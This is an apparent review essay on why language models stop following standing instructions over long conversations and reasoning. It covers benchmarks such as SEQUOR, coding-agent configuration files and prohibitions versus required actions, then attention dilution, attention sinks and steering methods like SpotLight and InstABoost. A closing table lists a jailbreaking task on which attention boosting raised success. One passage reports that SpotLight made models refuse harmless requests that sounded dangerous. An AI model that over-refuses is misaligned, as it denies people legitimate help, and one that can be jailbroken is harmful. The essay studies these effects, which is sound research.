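Li and colleagues published an early benchmark for standing rules in 2024. In it, two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, one as a simulated user and one as the agent being tested, each with its own system prompt. The 100 system prompts cover languages to speak, characters to play, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice responses. Each prompt has a probe question and a short program that scores the reply from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the score is the estimated probability that the reply is in French.

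After an eight-round conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with the probe question and had the agent answer again. The probe never became part of the conversation, so a probe in round 2 couldn't remind the agent of its rule when it answered in round 3.

In 200 conversations between two copies of Meta's Llama 2-chat-70B, one acting as the agent and the other as a simulated user, the agent's average score for following its own instruction fell over the eight rounds. The agent also gradually adopted the simulated user's instruction, although it saw only the user's messages. If the user had been told to be joyful, for example, the agent tended to become joyful too. Li and colleagues repeated the test without a system prompt for the simulated user and concluded that the competing instruction had not caused the agent's drift from its own. Copying the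 other speaker and losing one's own instruction may therefore be separate effects.

Llama 2 accepts only 4,096 tokens, so all of this happened within about 4,000 tokens of the rule. Some probes also give the agent a reason to break its rule, such as a question to a relentlessly happy character about its most disappointing experience. Li and colleagues suspected that a falling attention share contributes to the drift. They also blamed a mismatch in training, because developers trained such models to continue text or answer a single message, then used them for open-ended conversation. This second explanation is close to the weak form of the hypothesis, but they didn't train any models to test it.

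### Fifty turns with the same rule

*SEQUOR*, the benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, tests newer models in much longer conversations. Its 1,446 rules come from real chat logs and include replying only in Dutch, using no pronouns and ending every reply with "Thank you for asking". A language model wrote 50 questions for each of 200 simulated users and was told that no question should depend on the answer to an earlier one. The fiftieth question should therefore be no harder than the first. Each set of questions appears in seven versions that differ in when the rules are introduced, for a total of 1,400 conversations. A reply counts as correct only if it follows every rule then in force.

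The table gives the change in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points, for five of the seven versions. The other two replace or add rules every 5 turns instead of every 10.

| Version | Rules in force | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One rule from turn 1 | −26.1 | −10.5 |
| Tuples | Three rules from turn 1 | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| Replace 10 | A new rule replaces the old one every 10 turns | −22.7 | −11.5 |
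| Add 10 | One rule at turn 1, a second at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | −65.4 | −40.0 |
| Everything | Up to three at a time, added or replaced at random | −27.2 | −9.0 |

The abstract gives much smaller losses than the body of the paper. Its figures are more than 11 percent for one rule, over 40 for several, and more than 9 when rules change at random. These are close to the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, though it lost 10.5 points with one rule, not 11. The body gives averages over all eleven models: 26 points for one rule, which is more than twice the abstract's figure, 38 for three rules from the start, 63 for added rules, and 27 for random changes.

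The losses also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With a single rule, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points, Qwen3-4B lost 12.5 and Gemma 3-4B lost 54.5. The two 4B models are similar in size, so the gap between them might come from training. It might also come from architecture, since most of Gemma 3-4B's layers attend only to recent tokens.

Some rules may have been cut from the model's input. When a conversation outgrew the context window, the software dropped the oldest part, which could include a rule from turn 1. Canaverde and colleagues report that some models did exceed their context windows. Conversations with a single rule averaged 41,000 tokens, but those of GPT-oss-120B averaged 95,000, not counting its reasoning, and varied widely in length. Dropped text can't explain the losses in the Everything version, where every rule in force had arrived within the previous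 15 turns. But the number of rules in force can grow in that version, so distance isn't the only possible cause.

In Replace 10, the user cancels the old rule and gives a new one at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41. Each time, average accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1. By turn 41 the conversation was roughly 24,000 tokens long, so a long input didn't by itself stop the models from following a rule they had just received. The fall in accuracy between replacements must come from something that changes after the rule is given, and distance is the obvious candidate.

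The rule was in the same message as the question at turn 1 and at every replacement, but in an earlier message at all other turns. Part of the loss may come from that one-time change rather than from the thousands of tokens that follow.

Distance alone doesn't explain two other results. After a replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after turn 1. From turn 21, when Add 10 and Tuples both had three rules in force, Add 10 had the lower accuracy, although two of its rules were more recent.

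The model's own earlier replies could explain both. In Add 10, the first 20 replies come before the third rule, so most of them probably break it. After a replacement, the earlier replies follow the old rule instead of the new one. A model that imitates these replies would gradually stop following the newer rule. But imitation can't be very strong on the turn that introduces a rule, or accuracy wouldn't recover at each replacement.

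### A rule in a coding agent's configuration file

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. Developers often put standing rules for it in a configuration file that it reads at the start of a session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether the layout of such files affects how well agents follow the rules. The test rule told the agent, Claude Code, to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, Claude Code never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the rule.

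The study covers 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied four features of the configuration.

| Feature | Settings | Functions that followed the rule, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Line of the rule in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Length of the file in lines | 25, 100, 250, 500 | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
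| Number of configuration files | 1, 2, 4 | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect. That can mean there is no effect or that the data can't reveal one. A Bayes factor helps distinguish the two by comparing how probable the data are with and without an effect. For file length the factor was 0.096, so the data were about 10 times more probable if length had no effect. For the contradictory rule it was 0.053, so the data were about 19 times more probable if the rule had no effect. Both results favored "no effect" under every starting assumption McMillan tried.

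The results for position and number of files lack that support. McMillan could rule out effects larger than about 6 points for these two features, but not smaller ones. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom brought it only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens closer to the code. If that short distance mattered, compliance should have been highest with the rule at the bottom, but it was lowest there. The experiment is still weak evidence about how well models follow a rule 100,000 tokens away.

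Within sessions, the odds that the agent followed the rule did fall, by an average of 5.6 percent for each further function it wrote. Odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying. An agent that complies 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. At the average rate, ten further functions would lower those odds to about 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent compliance.

McMillan hadn't planned this analysis but noticed the pattern while examining the data. An unplanned finding needs confirmation in new data, because a researcher can look for patterns in many ways and report the one that stands out. This pattern is too strong in the main data to be a simple fluke, and it has the same direction in a second software project and with Claude Opus 4.6. Its shape and cause remain uncertain.

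The effect differed widely among the three tasks. The odds of compliance fell by 16.9 percent per function when the agent built an analytics page and by 4.5 percent when it reworked a sidebar, but showed no steady trend when it added a sign-in system. Compliance also depended on the kind of code. On the analytics page, compliance in component files, which hold reusable pieces of the interface, was 98 percent for the first three functions, 66 percent for functions 4 to 15 and 14 percent for functions 16 to 23. In files that define whole pages and layouts, it stayed high throughout, even at similar distances from the rule.

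The failures also started early and weren't permanent. In sessions with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function, but it still followed the rule in 55 percent of the functions after that. An agent that had lost the rule would have stopped writing the comment, since it never wrote one unprompted. In about a tenth of the sessions, the agent mentioned the rule but still broke it in 28 percent of its functions.

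Each of these sessions began with a single request, and the agent then worked alone, so the growing text between the rule and the next function was mostly code, tool output and the agent's own comments. In longer sessions, compaction could remove the rule altogether, which is a different problem from distance.

### Prohibitions and required actions

The kind of rule may matter as much as its distance, but two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on which kind models fail to follow. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had twelve models investigate an invented server failure. Each model read a policy file with eight rules at turn 2. The user kept asking it to continue, then asked for a detailed summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program checked the summary against every rule.

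Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four of the models. One, Gemma 4 31B, followed the rules almost perfectly at every turn. For the other three, the table gives the percentage of summaries that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 to 20 | 77 to 63 | 60 to 10 |
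| No code blocks | 100 to 53 | 100 to 100 | 100 to 93 |
| No headings | 100 to 87 | 100 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| No first person | 100 to 97 | 100 to 97 | 100 to 93 |
| No "however" | 100 to 100 | 100 to 97 | 100 to 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 to 100 | 57 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 to 100 | 37 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| End with an "AUDIT-OK" marker | 100 to 100 | 43 to 87 | 47 to 33 |

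The table supports a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep performing required actions. Most of the decline is in one prohibition, the ban on bullet points, though Mistral also increasingly ignored the ban on code blocks. Models mostly kept following the other three prohibitions. Nemotron and Qwen did not reliably include the closing marker, which was a required action. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of summaries that broke at least one rule rose in seven of the twelve models, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

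High compliance with a prohibition can also be misleading. Every version of the experiment included the policy file, so the results don't show how often the models would have broken each rule without it. For example, the word "however" may be rare in incident summaries even without a rule against it.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?*, by Avni Mittal, suggests the opposite. Mittal started with 90 prompts that combine a task with a format rule, such as a song that must end with a particular word, then added a second task. This could be a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more GSM8K problems, or a news article to summarize. Mittal tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

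Without the second task, the models followed 86 to 89 percent of the rules. One GSM8K problem lowered compliance by 2.5 to 10.7 points, and five lowered it by 17.0 to 19.5. With one problem added, compliance with rules about the exact ending fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall in any of the three, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek, by 11 points. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so these figures are rough.

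Mittal attributes the difference to when each rule applies. A ban on commas is relevant at every token, so the model keeps applying it, whereas a required ending matters only once, at the end. If this is right, prohibitions should also hold over many turns. Four of Gamage's five prohibitions mostly held in Nemotron and Qwen, but the ban on bullet points did not.

Many of the failures that Mittal counted as forgetting look more like disagreements about how much of the response a rule covers. Mittal read 187 responses that solved the second task but broke a format rule that the same model had followed when there was no second task. In 44 of them, the model wrote the required ending in the middle of the response and then kept writing. For example, one user asked o4-mini for a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended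 the song correctly and wrote the summary underneath. To satisfy the checker, it would have had to put the summary before the song.

By Mittal's descriptions, 169 of the 187 failures belong to categories in which the model followed the rule in one part of the response and broke it in another. DeepSeek, for example, avoided commas while rewriting a sentence but used two in the arithmetic that followed. Rather than losing track of the rule, the model may have taken it to apply only to the first task, which is often a natural reading of the prompt. A ban on an unusual word would rarely reveal this reading, because the second task seldom calls for that word.

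Models may also keep performing required actions over many turns because they can copy their earlier replies. A model that has begun ten replies with "STATUS:" has ten examples to copy. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no visible pattern to copy, but breaking it once leaves a bulleted list in the conversation, which the model may copy later. In Mittal's single responses, there are no earlier replies, so the model has no examples of the required ending to copy.

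Gamage considers this explanation but prefers attention dilution, the idea that the growing text draws attention away from the policy. Gamage argues that if copying kept required actions going, compliance would be uniformly high from turn 5, which it wasn't in Nemotron. This objection is weak because examples take several turns to build up. Nemotron's compliance with all three required actions was much higher at turn 25 than at turn 5, a rise that accumulating examples would produce but attention dilution would not.

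Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, Gamage proposes replacing all the earlier replies with perfect ones, then requesting the summary at a late turn. If the model still uses bullet points, imitation of its own mistakes can't be the reason.

A prohibition can also fail because the model writes more. If each line of a 40-line summary has a 1 percent chance of becoming a bullet point, about a third of summaries will contain at least one. Later summaries have more investigation to cover and may well be longer, and Gamage didn't adjust for their length. But Mittal's comma ban usually held, even though a single response offers even more chances to break it. The number of chances can therefore explain the decline only if the model also has a strong habit of doing what is banned, and bullet points are an obvious habit in technical summaries.

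The studies agree more about required endings than their titles suggest. At turn 25, Qwen began every summary with "STATUS:" but ended only a third of them with the required marker. Both rules came from the same policy file, so their distances from the point of use differed only by the length of one summary. A model can't miss the start of a reply, but it has to decide when the reply is over. This supports the part of Mittal's argument about deferred actions.

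Gamage also lengthened the input by about 10,000 tokens by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools. At turn 5, this reduced compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73 to 50 percent in Mistral and from 60 to 10 percent in Qwen. Many chat formats put tool descriptions before the conversation. If the formats used here did too, the descriptions didn't move the rules farther from the summary, so the drop would come from the input's length or content rather than from distance.

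Content seems to matter a good deal. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with equally intricate descriptions of monitoring probes, and estimates that the cloud tools' subject matter accounted for 62 percent of the harm in Gemini and all of it in Llama. Neither model is among the three in the table, so this doesn't show why those three failed.

Mittal also tried a more prominent format for the rules. The prompt began with "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", stated the rule, gave the task and ended with a reminder to follow the rule. Compliance rose to 90–100 percent in every condition. But the new prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model had only one task and it was clear what the rule covered. With one GSM8K problem, the average response shrank from 624 to 317 tokens.

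Those changes could account for much of the improvement. In another experiment, Mittal gave models between one and five rules and changed only whether the prompt ended with a reminder. The average gain was 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, and in some conditions the reminder lowered compliance. With only ten prompts in each condition, the individual results are unreliable, but they don't suggest that the final sentence caused the whole recovery.

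### Long reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes out its working, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. The working can run to thousands of tokens, so an instruction may be far from the answer even in the first reply of a conversation. For instance, if a user asks for the answer to an algebra problem in one sentence, the model writes out all the algebra before it writes that sentence.

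*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested models on MathIF, a benchmark that adds user constraints to mathematics problems. Longer chains of thought often reduced compliance with those constraints. Training models to reason often reduced it too, whether they learned from worked examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested models on tasks beyond mathematics. It compared their answers with and without a chain of thought on all 541 prompts in IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, and on more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, which combines several constraints. Reasoning helped the models satisfy constraints in some cases and hurt in others. Where it hurt, attention to the constraints was generally lower while the model wrote its answer.

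Distance is one possible reason, because the chain of thought separates the instruction from the answer. But longer chains also tend to come with harder problems, where other mistakes are more likely. Training is another possible reason. If developers reward a model mainly for correct answers, training does little to reinforce keeping a requested format. The effect of reasoning training in MathIF fits the weak form of the hypothesis, but such training also tends to make models write longer chains. A fair comparison would need models with different training and chains of equal length.

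Restating the constraint between the reasoning and the answer would also help to separate these causes, because it would shorten only the distance to the nearest copy of the constraint and leave the reasoning and the model the same. A full recovery would show that the training hadn't removed the model's ability to comply. If compliance stayed low, distance could hardly be the main problem. A partial recovery would be harder to interpret, because the restatement would also repeat the constraint.

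However, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) suggests that too much attention to constraints may interfere with solving the task. It compared successful and failed attempts, measuring what share of the tokens that received the most attention belonged to constraints, relative to the constraints' share of the text. This doesn't contradict *When Thinking Fails*, which concerns failure to obey the constraint rather than failure to solve the task. A model could pay enough attention to a format rule to follow it and still fail to solve the problem.

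Mittal's experiments show a similar effect. Across the three models, adding a format rule lowered accuracy by about 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and by 3 to 11 points on single GSM8K problems. Mittal's largest reported drop, from 93 to 27 percent for o4-mini, is between one problem without a rule and three problems with a rule. When o4-mini was given one problem at a time, adding the rule lowered its accuracy from 93.3 to 85.9 percent.

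## How attention to an instruction thins out

Attention weights add up to 1, so each new token in a text takes a little weight from the others, including the tokens of an instruction. Gamage preferred this effect, attention dilution, as an explanation for broken prohibitions. Other researchers call it attention decay or attention fading.

Suppose a text consists of *P* instruction tokens and *t* later tokens. Every instruction token has the same attention score, or logit, and every later token has a score lower by *D*. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so each instruction token gets $e^D$ times the weight of a later one. The instruction's attention share is then

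$$\pi=\frac{Pe^{D}}{Pe^{D}+t}.$$

When *D* is zero, attention is uniform, and the 50 tokens of the euro rule get 4.8 percent of the weight at the first price and 0.05 percent at the second. The rule gets half the weight when $Pe^D = t$, or $D = \ln(t/P)$, which is about 3.0 at 1,000 tokens and 7.6 at 100,000. If *D* stayed at 3.0, the rule's share would fall from half at the first price to 1 percent at the second.

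The advantage needed grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in distance, and trained heads can produce larger differences than that. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores for single queries in Pythia-160m, a small open model built for research. In layers 1 to 3 of the trained model, the median gap was 17 to 18, more than twice what the rule needs, though a few extreme tokens may account for much of that range. The arithmetic therefore allows a head to keep half its weight on the euro rule for 100,000 tokens, but the head would have to learn to do so for a query that mentions neither euros nor brackets.

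The formula also treats all later tokens alike, but a few high-scoring ones can do as much harm as a very long text. With *D* at 7.6, a later token that scores as high as the instruction takes as much weight as 2,000 ordinary ones. A 50-token rule to give prices in dollars could then take as much weight from the euro rule as 100,000 tokens of neutral text. This may partly explain why unanswered questions did so much more damage than encyclopedia text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

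### Level within a reply, lower in the next

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that one head of Llama 2-7B gave to the system prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. If the head attended equally to every token, the share would decline smoothly, regardless of turns. Late in a conversation, that decline would be hard to see within a reply, since going from 3,000 to 3,200 tokens would lower the share by only 6 percent of its value. But in an early reply, going from 100 to 300 tokens would more than halve it.

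Li and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically, picturing the system prompt's vectors as lying close to a narrow cone of directions. For a simplified transformer, they prove that if the model's matrices map this cone into itself, every token the model writes stays in nearly the same cone. The user's messages add vectors from outside the cone, which widen it and leave the instruction with a smaller part of it.

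This explanation is weaker than it seems, because even new tokens that stay inside the cone each add a term to the softmax denominator, so the proof doesn't imply that the instruction's share of attention stays level. The argument about user messages isn't rigorous either. If user tokens pointed in random directions, the proof guarantees that the cone would fill the whole space after roughly four times as many tokens as a vector has entries. For Llama 2-70B, whose vectors have 8,192 entries, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times the model's context window. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real messages aren't random and that they didn't track where most tokens lie within the cone. They also report that attention decay and instruction drift occur together, but don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

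One of their comparisons bears on the role of training. Llama 2-7B-chat has the same architecture as Llama 2-7B, but its developers trained it further with human feedback. The chat version kept more of its attention on the system prompt, although that share still declined over the conversation. The weak form of the hypothesis predicts this pattern of attention, but the comparison didn't measure compliance.

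### Attention sinks

Many heads put a large part of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) credits Xiao and colleagues with the usual explanation, which is that the weights have to add up to 1, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant.

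A token's meaning seems to have little effect on whether it becomes the sink. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the sink at the first position to a circuit spanning two blocks of the network and concluded that the sink arises from the structure of causal attention alone. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens. It found that in Llama 2-7B, the attention weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps at about layer 2, where the token's vector also suddenly becomes much longer.

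Sinks may be useful because they absorb attention weight that would otherwise lead a head to blend too many tokens together. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* attributes this idea to later work by Barbero and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about whether a sink holds any information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats a sink as a way for a head to do nothing, and a recent argument that it encodes global information that affects the output.

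A sink also changes the dilution formula. If its score is higher than that of an ordinary token by *S*, the instruction's share becomes

$$\pi=\frac{Pe^{D}}{Pe^{D}+t+e^{S}}.$$

When $e^S$ is much larger than *t*, a few hundred more tokens hardly change the denominator. For example, with *D* at 5 and *S* at 12, the euro rule gets 4.3 percent of the weight at both 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and still 2.7 percent at 100,000. A strong sink could therefore produce level stretches like those in Llama 2. If the markers that separate turns also act as sinks, each new turn would lower the share abruptly. This explanation needs no assumption about cones, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

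Attention weights are a poor measure of how much information a token contributes. A sink with 80 percent of the weight adds almost nothing to a head's output if its value vector is close to zero, so an instruction token with 1 percent can contribute more. Information also spreads between tokens from layer to layer. The tokens right after the euro rule take in some of its content, and a much later token can get that content from them without attending to the rule.

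### How fast a prompt's influence fades

Xiang therefore measured a prompt's effect on the model's hidden states, the vectors that the layers pass along. The experiment starts with pairs of prompts. Some pairs differ in a single word. Others are paraphrases, translations from English into French, or two unrelated sentences. Xiang put the same passage from Wikipedia after both prompts and compared the hidden states at the same point in it. The prompt offset is the difference

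$$\Delta_l(t)=h_l(x',t)-h_l(x,t),$$

where *x* and *x′* are the two prompts and $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer *l*, *t* tokens into the shared passage. Since everything after the prompts is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

A small offset could still be easy to detect if hidden states hardly varied otherwise. Xiang therefore used eight passages for each pair, isolated the part of the offset all eight shared, and compared it with the variation between passages. That variation stayed roughly constant in the trained models, so the prompt became harder to identify as the offset shrank.

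The offset shrank with distance t roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. If a short prompt is diluted uniformly, α is 1, and the offset falls to a tenth when the distance grows tenfold. With an α of 0.6, it falls to about a quarter. The table gives the average α for each of the four kinds of pairs, in models with random starting weights and after training.

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
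|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the prompt's influence fade faster. How much the prompts differ hardly affects the rate. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change. The influence faded a little more slowly for paraphrases, at 0.59.

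Xiang divided the attention output into two paths to explain the effect of training. On the direct path, a later token attends to the prompt itself, and on the relay path, it attends to another later token that already contains information from the prompt. The first layer has no relay path because the later tokens don't yet contain any information from the prompt.

In untrained Pythia-160m, relay supplied between 73 and 97 percent of the late offset in the layers after the first, with a larger share in deeper layers. Relay barely faded, while the direct path faded with an α of about 0.7. A network with random weights mixes all its tokens together, so traces of the prompt remain everywhere. Early in training, between 0.3 and 1 billion tokens, relay began to fade and α in the last layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68. The first token was still getting almost no attention then, so attention sinks can't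 have started the change.

By the end of training, the two paths partly cancelled, and only their sum gave a reliable rate. Attention weights predicted α only briefly, at around 1 to 2 billion training tokens. Before that, they didn't capture relay, and later most of the weight went to the sinks, which carried no information about the prompt.

The faster fading may not be a defect, since remembering whether an unrelated prompt mentioned rain or snow doesn't help a model predict the passage that follows. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages, the deep layers of the trained models kept the prompt's influence longer. One possible reason, which Xiang didn't test, is that coherent text gives those layers more relevant material to attend to.

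The trained models in the table also had no training in following instructions, so these results don't show how fast an assistant's rules fade. They do show that training can change how long a prompt's influence lasts in a fixed architecture, as the weak form of the hypothesis requires.

### What the theorem proves

The paper takes its title from a result in physics, that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang proved that a prompt's influence on the hidden states must eventually vanish if the text after it is fixed. The bound for a transformer with *L* layers is

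$$\delta_L(t)\le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

where $\delta_L$ is the length of the offset vector after the last layer and $C_L$ depends on the model's weights but not on *P* or *t*.

The proof has three steps. First, normalisation inside the model keeps attention scores within a fixed range, so no token can get more than a fixed multiple of the average weight. The prompt's total share therefore eventually falls at least as fast as *P*/*t*. Second, the offset in each layer is at most the sum of three terms: the offset at the same token one layer below, the average offset of the tokens since the prompt (the relay), and a direct contribution that shrinks as *P*/*t*. Third, each further layer of relay adds at most one factor of about ln *t*. The product of any fixed number of these factors grows more slowly than *t*, so they cannot stop the decline.

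The bound is informative only when *t* is far larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where Δ here is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. For trained Pythia-160m, $e^{\Delta}$ is at least 10 million, so a 50-token prompt would need far more than 500 million tokens after it for the bound to be informative, which is beyond practical text lengths. The measured values of α neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

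Those measurements cover only small models and passages of up to about 2,000 tokens. If an α of 0.6 held from the first price to the second, about 6 percent of the offset would be left, but no measurement reaches that far. In the trained Qwen models, the fading slowed in most layers toward the end of the window, so the simple power law may not continue. The theorem also doesn't cover models with sliding windows or recurrent states.

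Even a vanishing offset wouldn't mean that the instruction is gone, since its own keys and values remain in the cache.

### What the text itself carries

All these results depend on holding the later text fixed. In ordinary use the model writes that text, and the instruction can shape it. Xiang let Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m continue freely from different prompts, then trained a simple classifier to identify the starting prompt from a short stretch of output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect changes in the prompt's detail, wording or genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with 81 percent accuracy for Qwen and 84 percent for Pythia, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

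When the same passage followed each prompt, the influence of the prompt's language on the hidden states of trained Pythia-160m faded almost as fast as that of a one-word change. In free writing, the language usually persisted because each French sentence makes the next one likely to be in French too. Even so, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 texts from each prompt switched language partway through. The test used only three scenes.

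When a model is told to reply in French, each sentence it writes gives it a nearby example to follow in the next. An instruction to give prices in euros produces an example only where there is a price. If the second price comes 90,000 tokens after the first, the model has to attend to the instruction itself or to a distant example. So even when two instructions are equally far back, the model may need to attend to one much more than the other.

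### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt tokens, leaving out the first token. The bonus was

$$s\,\ln\frac{q+1}{P},$$

where *q* is the position of the token that is attending and *s* sets the strength. At a strength of 1, the bonus exactly offsets the shrinking share under uniform attention. A control experiment gave a comparable bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared passage. The cost is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

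| Strength in Pythia-160m | α in the last layer, bonus on prompt | Perplexity | α in the last layer, control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | | 0.65 | |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The bonus on the prompt slowed the fading much more than the control did, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect. A version fitted to each head separately stopped the fading entirely but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent.

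Xiang concludes convincingly that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. This is not very surprising, because a prompt will keep affecting a model made to keep attending to it. The conclusion does not settle whether the fading makes models break rules.

Xiang tested the bonus on two instruction-tuned Qwen models, using a system prompt to answer only in French. Over 2,048 tokens, Qwen 2.5-0.5B-Instruct stayed entirely in French in 31 percent of its outputs without the bonus and in 94 percent with the bonus at half strength. For the 1.5B model, the share rose from 84 percent without the bonus to between 94 and 100 percent with it.

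The bonus also made the models talk about the instruction. In the 1.5B model, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. The test forced the models to keep writing to a fixed length, so much of this discussion was filler after a story had ended.

A constant bonus of the same average size worked about as well as one that grew with distance. Without a bonus, 78 percent of the 1.5B model's eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 91 percent with the stronger growing bonus and 88 percent with the matching constant one. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so chance could explain the differences.

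If distance were the main problem, the growing bonus should have an advantage. But at that strength it rises by only 0.75 between 100 and 2,000 tokens, so an advantage would have been very hard to detect in these conversations. A test over 100,000 tokens would be much more informative.

### Steering attention toward instructions

The method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, split-softmax, works on the weights after the softmax. It raises the instruction's share π to the power *k*, a number between 0 and 1, and scales down all other weights so that the total is still 1:

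$$\pi'=\pi^{k}.$$

When *k* is 0.5, a share of 4.8 percent becomes 22 percent and a share of 0.05 percent becomes 2.2 percent. The method raises small shares proportionally more than large ones, so a hundredfold decline becomes a tenfold one.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on Llama 2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. They compared methods at settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by similar amounts. Overall, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did, but it did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse late. If a falling attention share were the whole problem, split-softmax should have been most useful late, although it only reduces the decline in attention.

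Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, instead set a minimum share of attention for the instruction. Their method, SpotLight, checks this share in every head and layer. If the share is below a target, usually 10 percent, SpotLight adds the logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current share to the instruction's attention scores. At a share of 0.05 percent, this multiplies the instruction's weights by 200 before the softmax rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The new share is 9.1 percent, slightly short of the target.

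SpotLight raised the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction. The share rose in all seven models, including from 42 to 51 percent in Llama 3.1-8B. Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average relative improvement of 26 percent, but the relative improvements of the individual models average about 18 percent. The 26 percent figure matches the result for Qwen 2.5-3B, the model that gained most.

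Their multi-turn test is more relevant to distance. Over five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2 percent without SpotLight and 9.3 percent with it, so thinning attention seems to be part of the problem. But half of the decline remained even though SpotLight kept the instruction's share of attention at 9 percent or more throughout. Something other than that share must have caused the rest, perhaps competition from earlier replies, or heads that attend to the instruction without using it well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also involved fairly short replies, and Venkateswaran and Contractor leave very long contexts to future work.

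A high target can make the output incoherent, and in a test of refusals it made models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. SpotLight also didn't improve compliance with requests to be helpful or supportive.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed target can leave too little attention for the user's question. Their method, InstABoost, adds the same constant *B* to the instruction's attention scores everywhere. In their theory, the instruction and the rest of the text supply competing rules, and the constant makes each instruction rule $e^B$ times as strong relative to its competitors. If *B* is too large, the model loses details it needs for the task.

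They compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average percentage of successes in five groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Instruction only | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a persona | 86.0 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Answering questions | 62.5 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

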